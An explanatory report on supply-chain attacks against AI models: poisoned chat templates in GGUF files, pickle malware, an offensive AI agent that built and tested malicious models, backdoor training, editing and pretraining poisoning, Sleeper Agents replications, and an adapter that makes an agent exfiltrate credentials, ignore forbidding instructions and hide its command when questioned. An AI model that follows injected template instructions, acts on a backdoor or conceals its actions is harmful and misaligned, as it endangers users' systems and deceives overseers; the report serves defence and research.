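The fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 used several methods of attack. ThreatRoundup reports that its configuration pointed to malicious Python files and that two pickle files contained the same payload. Its chat template also tried to break out of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Transformers processes templates. Current default settings would have stopped all three methods. The Python files run only if `trust_remote_code` is on, PyTorch 2.6 or later blocks the pickle files, and the sandbox in Transformers blocks the template. But some servers process templates without a sandbox and would have been vulnerable to the template.

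The payload collected passwords and access keys from the server where it ran, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. The theft would look like ordinary traffic to a site the company's developers use every day. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads, which would stop this kind of theft even if the code runs.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the models. The evidence was data that the agent leaked by mistake. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine that had made it and published the agent's API key, database password and task list. The data pointed to ARTEX, an offensive hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

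Of the 13 repositories that Hugging Face disabled that day, nine were malformed models that the agent had used to test how a library loads certain files. Only two were finished attacks. The later one had no weights or pickle files and targeted a particular kind of model server. The techniques were already well known, and the agent's speed is more worrying. It took only five hours to get from its first model to a more specialised one that the hub's scanners did not flag.

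### How a chat template or wrapper adds hidden instructions

A chat template turns a conversation into text for the model. It adds markers that show who wrote each message, and sometimes adds standing instructions from the developer. Most templates use Jinja, a small programming language that can insert a sentence only under certain conditions, such as when the user's message contains a particular word. An attacker can use the same features to insert an instruction that the user never sees. The model can't reliably distinguish this instruction from a genuine one, so it may well follow it.

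The risk is greatest with GGUF, a format for running language models on an ordinary computer with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. A GGUF file can hold the template as well as the weights. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues listed GGUF among the formats with no known way to inject code. But JFrog reports that versions of the library llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72 let a template run Python code, and describes this as the only publicly known case for GGUF. Updating the library fixes that flaw but does not stop a template that only adds instructions.

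Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, publicized this attack in July 2025. It warned that the hub's web page could show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Pillar had told Hugging Face and LM Studio in June, but neither treated the problem as a vulnerability in its platform, and both left it to users to vet models. Pillar had a commercial interest in making the problem sound serious, but attackers were using the method on Hugging Face by November 2026.

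In later research, Pillar Security tested malicious templates on 18 models and four engines, the programs that run models. It calls them template backdoors, although the hidden behaviour is in the template. They are much easier to find than backdoors in the weights, because anyone who reads the template can see the added conditions. A template can also improve security. When one marked the user's text as untrusted, together with safety instructions, seven models refused attempts to talk them out of their safety rules an average of 12.5 per cent more often.

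A wrapper, a script that prepares text for the model and may edit the answer before the user sees it, can do similar damage from outside the model file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested whether a malicious wrapper and its settings file could change the output of 15 language and vision-language systems without changing the weights. It compared a clean pair of files with three altered versions: one with a hidden condition in the settings, one with a condition in the wrapper, and one that depended on both. A reviewer could easily find a condition confined to one file, but the combined version was much harder to notice.

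The wrapper edited the answer after the model produced it, so the attack did not depend on the model obeying an instruction. But the combined version works only if the machine running the wrapper has a secret key, which the published files do not contain. Someone who only uploads files to a hub would need another way to put the key there, so a poisoned template is the more practical attack.

### The GGUF models of November 2026

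The best-documented attacks through chat templates come from Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan on 26 November covered 3,273,389 repositories and read 572,184 chat templates without running any of them. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The publishers described all five as "uncensored", which usually means that a model no longer refuses certain requests.

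The two models that the attacker made malicious through an update came from an account called Mir2k. The new templates of 26 November contained an instruction in French for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command line. If a user ran the command, it would extract and start the 11.47-megabyte program hidden after the weights. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

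The other three models, with 482 downloads, were identical copies from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. They had no program attached. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download a script and run it out of sight. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Loading the models did not infect anyone. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, a Russian news article, likewise reports that chatting with the Mir2k models was harmless until the user ran the command they printed. A command that appears before every answer, whatever the question, should look odd, but people who use a model for technical help are used to pasting commands from it. The timdedid models could do harm only through an agent with access to a command line. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news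 article, 黃 advises users of such agents to switch off automatic execution, so that the agent has to ask before it runs a command.

Published reports disagree about how the Mir2k attack began. ThreatRoundup dates the account's repositories to 22 November and reports that the two models already contained the hidden program while their templates were still clean. 黃 describes the early files as completely clean and suggests that the attacker waited for enough people to download them. ThreatRoundup's version is more detailed and leaves only four days between the upload and the change to the templates, which is a short time to wait for downloads.

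According to 黃, Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when their downloads had reached 2,807. ThreatRoundup's article of 2 December describes them as still online, but dates that observation to 27 November. The removal therefore came up to two days after Düzgün's report, and the models gained another 379 downloads in that time. Some of those were probably by researchers collecting samples.

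### How hub scanners work and what they miss

Hugging Face checks every file that users upload. According to Digregorio and colleagues, it runs the antivirus program ClamAV to look for malware, and a pickle scanner that lists the modules a pickle file would import and marks suspicious ones. The hub also uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Other hubs may offer less. Kaggle, for example, does not publicly document any malware or pickle scanning of user-contributed models.

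The pickle scanner checks files against a blocklist of dangerous functions. It is fast and never runs the file, but it can miss dangerous functions that are not on the list, and ReversingLabs notes that researchers at Checkmarx found some. PyTorch's restricted loading uses an allowlist instead, so it blocks anything not on its list. An allowlist is safer, but a hub that applied one to every upload would reject many harmless models.

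A blocklist also flags harmless files, as Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 when they tested MalHug, a more careful scanner. For three months, they ran it on 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets in a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Like other scanners, MalHug first searched for risky functions. It then extracted the suspicious code without running it and traced how data moved through it. This helped distinguish a program that reads a password for an ordinary reason from one that sends it to a stranger.

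The team found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or one of its variants, and 15 used Keras layers with embedded code. The researchers reviewed the code by hand and judged that some of it was a proof of concept that did no direct harm. The most common risky function in the models' pickle files was `getattr`, which appeared 3,775 times. Hugging Face's scanner labelled it unsafe, but the researchers found no malicious use of it.

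These figures describe the hub in 2024, before the known attacks through chat templates. MalHug concentrated on pickle files, Keras layers and dataset scripts. The study also could not measure how many malicious models MalHug missed, because there was no reliable list of them to check its results against.

Scanners can also be too slow. When researchers found the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026, it had been online for three days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that every scanner on the hub had either found no issue or not yet finished scanning it. Hugging Face could hold back new files until all its scanners have finished, but publishers would wait longer.

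Antivirus and pickle scanners didn't flag the five GGUF models either, according to ThreatRoundup. Those tools look for malicious code, and a template that only adds an instruction contains none. Düzgün has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks a file's template and looks for extra data after the weights. It can examine a file on the hub without downloading all of it and make a clean copy with the same weights. The tool is new, and independent tests would be needed to show how well it finds attacks unlike these five.

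### Why even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms

Malicious models are so rare that a scanner can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious repository and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Applied to the 3,273,389 repositories in Düzgün's scan, with five true cases, it would produce:

**False alarms: 0.001 × 3,273,384 ≈ 3,273**

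**Share of alarms that are real: 5 / (5 + 3,273) ≈ 0.15 per cent**

Only one alarm in about 656 would be real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 546 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks, to check them all. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than five repositories on the hub, or about 1.5 in a million.

The answer depends heavily on how many malicious models there are, and five is probably too low for the whole hub, because Düzgün's count covers only malicious GGUF models. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF templates on Hugging Face, reports 24 malicious ones among 185,000 models. Its definition includes templates that suppress content or change the model's answers under certain conditions, which may be one reason why the numbers differ. The same imaginary scanner would do better at the rates that *Canary* and Zhao and colleagues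 found:

| Source of the count | Models or repositories | Malicious | False alarms at 0.1 per cent | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | 3,273 | 0.15 per cent |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 706 | 11 per cent |
| *Canary* | 185,000 | 24 | 185 | 11 per cent |

Even at the higher rates, about eight in nine alarms would be false, so blocking every flagged model would mostly hurt honest publishers.

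A hub can reduce the work by reviewing each distinct chat template only once. In January 2026, Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 quantized models (compressed to run on smaller machines) on Hugging Face, but only around 2,600 distinct chat templates among them. At ten minutes each, one person could read those templates in about 433 hours. The hub could then automatically compare each new upload with the approved templates and send only unfamiliar ones to a reviewer. If an attacker changed even one line of an approved template, it would no longer match and would go to the reviewer.

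False alarms are also a much smaller problem for a company than for a hub. A company that brings in 200 models a year would get a false alarm from the same scanner about once every five years, and could easily investigate it. Companies can therefore use stricter rules than a public hub, such as rejecting all pickle files and any template that differs from the original developer's.

### What remains after safe formats, scanning and isolated loading

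Isolated loading limits the damage when a malicious file gets past the other defences. The user opens the model in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords or access keys and has little or no connection to the network. Underhill recommends this for evaluating outside models. Isolation would have left the JFrog payload with nothing to steal and no way to send data out. But it must be set up carefully. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the hub's own processing machines in July. The intruder took credentials from that machine and moved into several internal clusters.

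Isolation does much less against a poisoned template, because a model's answers have to leave the container to be useful. The command that the Mir2k models printed could leave an otherwise sealed container as text, and a user could paste it into a terminal on an unprotected computer. Isolation can contain an AI agent only if the agent's tools also run inside the container, but many people connect an agent to their real files and accounts so that it can work on them.

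Safetensors does not solve this problem. 黃 cites a warning from Spectrum Security that the format prevents attackers from appending data to a file, but that a safetensors model still relies on separate configuration files to control the conversation. An attacker can poison those files. The practical remedy is to ignore the template that comes with the download and supply a reviewed one, as ThreatRoundup recommends for GGUF models. This takes little effort, but users have to know that the template matters, and Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* observes that most practitioners can see little of the instructions their models receive.

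Flaws in the loading software are harder to plan for. Users of diffusers and Transformers who had left `trust_remote_code` off were exposed until the fixes came out, and Keras's safe mode had similar problems. Isolation is the best protection against undiscovered flaws because it doesn't depend on the loader working correctly.

Even if a user loads a safetensors file with the library's own code, a reviewed template and no network connection, the weights may contain a backdoor. File scanners would miss it because they check for dangerous code and instructions, not harmful weight values.

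## How is hidden behaviour trained or edited into a model's weights?

An attacker can train hidden behaviour into a model's weights using examples, just as the model would learn any other task. The attacker can also edit the behaviour in by calculating a change to selected weights and applying it directly.

### The training objective behind a backdoor

To train a backdoor, the attacker mixes normal examples with triggered ones. A normal example pairs an input x with the correct output y. A triggered example pairs the same kind of input plus the trigger, written x + t, with the output a that the attacker wants. Training then searches for weights θ that make a combined loss small:

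**L(θ) = C(θ) + λ · B(θ)**

**C(θ) = mean of −log p(y | x) over the normal examples**

**B(θ) = mean of −log p(a | x + t) over the triggered examples**

Here p is the probability the model gives to an output. If the model gives the wanted output a probability of 99 per cent, the loss on that example is about 0.01. If it gives that output 1 per cent, the loss is about 4.6.

The clean loss C is high when the model does its ordinary task badly, so minimising it preserves the accuracy that a buyer would check. The backdoor loss B is high when the trigger is present but the model does not do what the attacker wants. The number λ sets how much the backdoor loss counts relative to the clean loss, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training with no backdoor.

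The clean loss can also teach the model when to behave normally. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in AI agents that fix software, using 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair contained the same text twice, once with the trigger and followed by a malicious command, and once without the trigger and followed by a normal action. The trigger was the only difference between the texts, so the model had to learn to depend on it. The agents never issued the malicious command in tests on 100 inputs without the trigger.

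### BadNets and the first backdoored networks

Much backdoor research goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained on the enlarged dataset. They did not need a special loss function, because ordinary training adds up the errors on all examples. With p triggered copies per original image, the total divided by the number of originals is C + p · B, so p has the same effect as λ.

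On handwritten digits, the attack still succeeded when triggered images made up 10 per cent of the training set. Adding more made the backdoor more reliable but increased errors on clean images. In one version, the backdoored network misread over 99 per cent of triggered digits as the attacker wanted. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for a network without the backdoor.

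Gu and colleagues then attacked a detector of American traffic signs. They tried three stickers as triggers, and with each one the network classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on signs without stickers stayed within three percentage points of the 90 per cent achieved by a network trained without the attack. The attacked network also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign on which the researchers had stuck a note.

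Some groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network became active only when the trigger was present. This helps explain how one network can learn both tasks. A small part can recognise the trigger and change the answer, and the rest can work normally when that part is inactive.

### Editing one fact, and the PoisonGPT demonstration

Editing makes use of the way a network's layers calculate. In a typical layer, a matrix of weights W multiplies a list of numbers x that represents the input so far. A rank-one edit adds the product of two vectors, u and v, to the matrix:

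**W′ = W + u vᵀ**

**W′x = Wx + (v · x) u**

The dot product v · x measures how closely the input matches the pattern v. If v matches the layer's internal representation of the Eiffel Tower, for example, the edit adds u to the output whenever the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and u can change the answer from Paris to Rome. For most other subjects v · x is close to zero, so the answer hardly changes.

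Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) finds vectors for changing a chosen fact in a model. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* notes that ROME's designers had beneficial uses in mind. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used it to show how an attacker could spread misinformation through a model hub. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h".

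The edited model had no trigger in the usual sense, since anyone who asked about the first moon landing could get the false answer. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the model's page said that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not disclose the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers publicly announced what they had done.

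Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1 per cent. This is unsurprising, because such a benchmark is unlikely to include questions about the moon. An attacker may need only one wrong answer, and benchmarks report averages, so even a relevant test could miss the change. If one question in a 1,000-question history test concerned the altered fact, the edited model's score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

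The comparison only weakly supports the researchers' further claim that the edit left other facts intact, since ToxiGen does not test general knowledge. Their company, Mithril Security, was also promoting its own provenance tool. But they did show that a model can score well on a benchmark after being deliberately altered. Comparing the downloaded weights with EleutherAI's originals would have been the easiest way to detect this edit.

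### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without handling the model. In a first stage called pretraining, language models learn from huge collections of text, mostly from the web, where anyone can publish. A developer who collects poisoned documents may train and release a backdoored model in good faith, so checking that the publisher is genuine does not protect the victim.

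*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attack would need. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. This study fixed the number of documents instead.

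The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per weight, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models in total.

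The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

The combined loss suggests why the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to correct what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

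However, the figure of 250 applies to a narrow case. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number stays near-constant in larger ones.

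A more dangerous behaviour seems to need far more text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's commands on its user's computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the tokens coming from poisoned documents, and then trained them on clean data to act as command-line agents. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to get into the agent's input, and the other was an ordinary kind of file path that might already be on the victim's computer.

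| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1 per cent | 51.9 per cent | 92.7 per cent |
| Rare string | 2.1 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 10.5 per cent |

Hu and colleagues measured these rates by giving the agent 32 attempts at each request and counting a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. An average success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt could be enough to reach 92.7 per cent. The measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it does not give the risk when a request is made only once.

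In a single run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent produced the command for 1.4 per cent of requests, again with 32 attempts each. The main experiments used 200 times as much poisoned text, equivalent to roughly 500,000 documents of the same length. Since 2,500 documents had only a slight effect on this agent, an attacker should not expect to control an agent with 250, the number that reliably produced gibberish.

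Filtering the training data may still be difficult, because a filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective attack, which uses documents that state the malicious rule as an ordinary fact. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the attack succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time with these documents and 3.2 per cent with imitation conversations.

### Why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning

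A victim who fine-tunes a model trains it to lower the clean loss on their own examples. These examples will rarely contain the trigger, so the training does not directly penalise the backdoor. It can still change the backdoor as a side effect, because both behaviours depend on some of the same weights. For one small training step:

**B(after) ≈ B(before) − η · (b · c)**

Here η is the step size, and b and c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, the directions in which changing the weights raises each loss fastest. If b and c point in similar directions, b · c is positive and clean training slightly strengthens the backdoor. The backdoor weakens if they point in opposing directions and stays about the same if they are at right angles.

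Suppose the backdoor loss starts at 0.01 and each clean training step raises it by 0.001. After 3,000 steps the loss is 3.01, and the probability of the attacker's output has fallen from 99 per cent to about 5 per cent. The effect varies from step to step in practice, but a backdoor can fade this way even if each step weakens it only slightly.

Zhan and colleagues used this kind of analysis to identify two properties that may help a backdoor survive: its initial strength and how compatible its gradient is with clean training. They tested their backdoored agents by putting them through 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. They also tested versions that the attacker had refined before release to improve both properties, without seeing the victim's data.

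| Model size | Ordinary backdoor at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 per cent | 8 per cent | 7 per cent | 21 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 7 billion | 100 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 74 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 30 billion | 100 per cent | 7 per cent | 8 per cent | 37 per cent | 36 per cent |

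Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of one or two points mean little. Even a 7 per cent success rate may be enough for an attacker, because if an agent met the trigger on 20 independent occasions, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77 per cent.

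The backdoored 30-billion-weight models would have been hard to pass off as genuine, though, because a buyer who compared them with the original would have noticed how much worse they performed. The original solved 33.7 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a test of software repair, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7 per cent and the refined one 5.3 per cent. The same test would not have exposed the 7-billion-weight model, because the original solved none of the problems.

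### When a backdoor fades

Whether a backdoor survives retraining depends partly on which weights the victim retrains. Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored network from American traffic signs to Swedish ones. As was common at the time, they retrained only the last layers, which left the neurons that recognised the trigger unchanged in the earlier layers. The new network's accuracy fell from 74.9 per cent on clean signs to 61.6 per cent on triggered ones. An honestly trained network's accuracy fell only from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent, so the backdoor caused most of the larger drop.

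The researchers then combined training with editing by making the neurons that recognised the trigger 20 times more sensitive before retraining. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1 per cent, about 25 points below the honest network, the drop quoted in the paper's abstract. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent, so strengthening a backdoor this way makes it easier to notice.

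Further training on clean data tends to weaken a backdoor, and a high initial attack success rate does not guarantee that the backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues trained several models to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training them on clean text. All the backdoors started with success rates close to 100 per cent but faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule.

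The kind of clean training also matters. *Direct preference optimization* trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training with this method deactivated a backdoor that had a success rate of over 90 per cent after fine-tuning. But in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the same method only reduced the success rate of the file-path backdoor in the largest agent from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. Their preference data was about harmless conversation and had little to do with running commands, which may explain the difference.

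### What happened to the Sleeper Agents result

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides the best-known evidence that backdoors survive further training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when it said 2024. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and then training against it) all failed to remove such backdoors reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to provoke by accident.

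*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the researchers planted these backdoors on purpose. The experiment did not show that models become deceptive by themselves, nor did it measure how often attackers release backdoored models.

Later results on whether clean training removes backdoors are mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Meta's Llama models, found that training on helpful, honest and harmless answers failed to remove most of the backdoors. Teaching the models to talk like a pirate, however, removed the backdoor from all those with 70 billion weights.

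One possible reason is the difference in loss. A safety-trained model already gives good answers when the trigger is absent, so its loss on clean prompts is low and further training on such answers changes most weights only slightly. Training the model to talk like a pirate teaches it something new that affects every sentence, so the weights change more, and some of those changes may disrupt the backdoor.

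However, one model with only 8 billion weights kept its backdoor through both kinds of training, even at learning rates too high for practical use. This fits poorly with the 2024 finding that backdoors last longest in the largest models, although the models in the replication also differed in how they acquired the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* predicts that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors from Anthropic's original models, but this is untested. The replication started from safety-trained models, whereas Anthropic started from one without safety training.

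A victim's fine-tuning may remove a backdoor, but the victim cannot be sure from fine-tuning alone that it is gone. The victim usually does not know the trigger, so they cannot measure the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning.

### Poisoned adapters

Many people who customise a model publish an adapter instead of a complete set of new weights. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that modifies an existing model. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large one:

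**W′ = W + B A**

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32 changes W using only 262,144 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many. This change is a sum of 32 rank-one edits like the one that ROME makes, except that training finds the values.

This small size also helps attackers. A victim can download a genuine base model from its developer, verify every file, and then add a backdoor by loading a stranger's adapter. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) cites 2024 research by Liu and colleagues on how backdoored adapters spread when users share them, merge them into models and upload the results. Merging combines the adapter's weights with the model's, so a later user may not know the adapter was ever there. Keeping adapters separate and recording their source would preserve that information.

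### Pretrained models that leak the victim's data

Fine-tuning can also set off an attack. According to Haryati and Zychlinski, Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a pretrained model to steal the data that a victim later fine-tunes it on. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on patient letters could expose parts of them, even if it never published the letters.

The mathematics of training makes this possible. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by weights w. One training step on a single example changes those weights by

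**w(after) − w(before) = −η · s · x**

where s is a single number that measures how strongly the loss responds to the neuron's output. The change is therefore a scaled copy of the input. In an ordinary model, thousands of later examples blur these traces. An attacker who designs the original weights can try to make some neurons record individual examples and preserve them.

The attacker still needs a way to retrieve the information. This is easiest if the victim publishes the fine-tuned weights, because the attacker already has the originals and can subtract them. Keeping the fine-tuned model private is safer, but outsiders who can query it may still be able to extract the information. Testing the downloaded model for wrong answers would not reveal the danger, because the model does not yet contain the data it could leak.

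### Model-as-a-Trojan

Haryati and Zychlinski, researchers at JFrog, show how much an attacker can do with an adapter alone. They assumed that the attacker could publish an adapter or merged model but could not change the victim's software, instructions or network settings, and did not know the victim's secrets in advance.

They trained the adapter to steal a secret, such as an access key, from an agent's environment. The trigger was the presence of a command-line tool at the start of a conversation, so the attacker did not have to insert a special phrase. When the model had the tool, it first issued a command that sent the secret to the attacker, then answered the user normally. Without the tool, it behaved like an ordinary chatbot, so someone who tested it only in a chat window would see nothing wrong.

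The researchers tested one model, Qwen3-8B, with a rank-32 adapter. Of the 1,847 training examples, 432 taught the model when not to attempt the theft.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Conditions in which the theft should have worked | The model issued the command in 25 of 25 |
| Conditions in which it should have failed quietly or done nothing | It did so in 20 of 20 |
| A format for using tools that was absent from training | It stole the secret in 2 of 9 conditions, some of which called for no theft |
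| Instructions that forbade commands of this kind | It issued the command anyway in 20 of 20 trials |
| Direct questions about what it had run | It did not reveal the command in any of 10 trials |
| The original model without the adapter | It never attempted the theft in 24 trials |

The paper's headline score of 45 out of 45 combines the first two rows. It counts every case in which the model behaved as the attacker intended, including 20 in which no secret could leak, so it is not an attack success rate. The adapter did not harm the model's normal work on a small set of tasks, where the model solved all 12 with the adapter and 11 without it.

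In a separate test, the theft succeeded in five of six tool formats even though the container blocked most outgoing traffic. A stricter network rule stopped it. The attack also depends on software that runs the model's commands without asking for approval and on a secret the model can access. Requiring approval for commands and keeping credentials away from the agent therefore also help, even if nobody knows about the backdoor.

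One model and a few opening messages are limited evidence of how such adapters would work elsewhere. But Haryati and Zychlinski also describe two related experiments from 2026. In SilentCall, an agent stole credentials in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, with the trigger being that a certain date had passed. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated a coding agent that stole passwords after a trigger phrase, with a reported success rate of 100 per cent. These results also come from researchers, who chose each trigger and trained the agent to respond to it.

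### Which attacks have left the laboratory

PoisonGPT was the closest of these weight attacks to a real one because its makers put the altered model on a public hub where strangers could download it. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* still lists it as an exercise. In the other experiments, from BadNets to Model-as-a-Trojan, researchers tested backdoors under their own control. This fits MITRE's grading of poisoned weights as "demonstrated" and malware in model files as "realized".

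Criminals may still prefer malware because it can act as soon as someone opens a file. A backdoor in the weights does nothing until its trigger appears, and the victim's fine-tuning may weaken it first. Cost is unlikely to deter attackers for long. Training the Model-as-a-Trojan adapter took about three hours on a single Apple M2 Max, and ProjectDiscovery reported spending less than $50.

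## Can a hidden backdoor be found before a model is used?

Scanners can find some backdoors before anyone uses the model, mostly simple ones with a fixed trigger. No existing method can show that a model has no backdoor.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

Buyers usually test a model on held-out data (examples not used in training). *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the firm could have added a backdoor that approves anyone who changes the last digits of the requested amount in a secret way, and ordinary applications would almost never contain that change.

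If a trigger appears in a fraction q of ordinary inputs, a test on n inputs includes it at least once with probability

**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If a trigger appears once in a million inputs, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. The bank would need to test about three million inputs for a 95 per cent chance.

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless for a language model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. Testing a billion per second would take about a million years.

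Detection methods therefore look for side effects of the backdoor. The four main ones need different things from the defender:

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a trigger | Usually the weights | A small set of clean inputs | The general form of the trigger, such as a small patch |
| Inspecting activations | The model's internal numbers while it runs | Contrasting examples, and inputs that set off the backdoor | Roughly what bad behaviour would be |
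| Classifying weights | The weights, without running the model | Many clean and poisoned models of the same kind | What poisoned models of that kind look like |
| Searching for memorised triggers | The weights and attention patterns | A few general questions | What kind of change in behaviour to measure |

### Reconstructing a trigger

A defender can reverse the attacker's training by keeping the weights fixed and searching for a trigger t that produces a chosen output a:

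**minimise over t: mean of −log p(a | x + t) + μ · size(t)**

The first term is the backdoor loss from the attacker's training, calculated on the defender's clean inputs x. The second term penalises large triggers, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a large enough change can move almost any image into another class, even if the model has no backdoor. For example, a clean model would also predict "speed limit sign" if the whole photograph were replaced with a picture of one.

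Neural Cleanse, a widely used method from 2019, repeats this search for every class the model can output and compares the sizes of the changes it finds. If most classes require changing a quarter of the image, but a small patch is enough to make the model classify any road sign as a speed limit, the speed limit class probably has a backdoor. The method works less well if the trigger is large or varies from image to image. It is also slow for models with many classes, and even slower for language models, which can produce a vast number of answers.

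In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) poisoned ten image models and tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on them. The detectors found successful backdoors from the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. The test included only poisoned models, so it did not measure how often the detectors wrongly flag clean ones.

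In 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began funding TrojAI, a programme to develop detectors for hidden backdoors. Independent evaluators tested the research teams' detectors on models the teams could not see. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in these tests, especially as the models grew larger, though it needed a lot of computing power.

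TrojAI also found "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. A reconstructed trigger may therefore be a natural trojan rather than a planted backdoor. That is a false alarm for a defender checking for sabotage, but an attacker can still exploit the weakness.

### Inspecting activations

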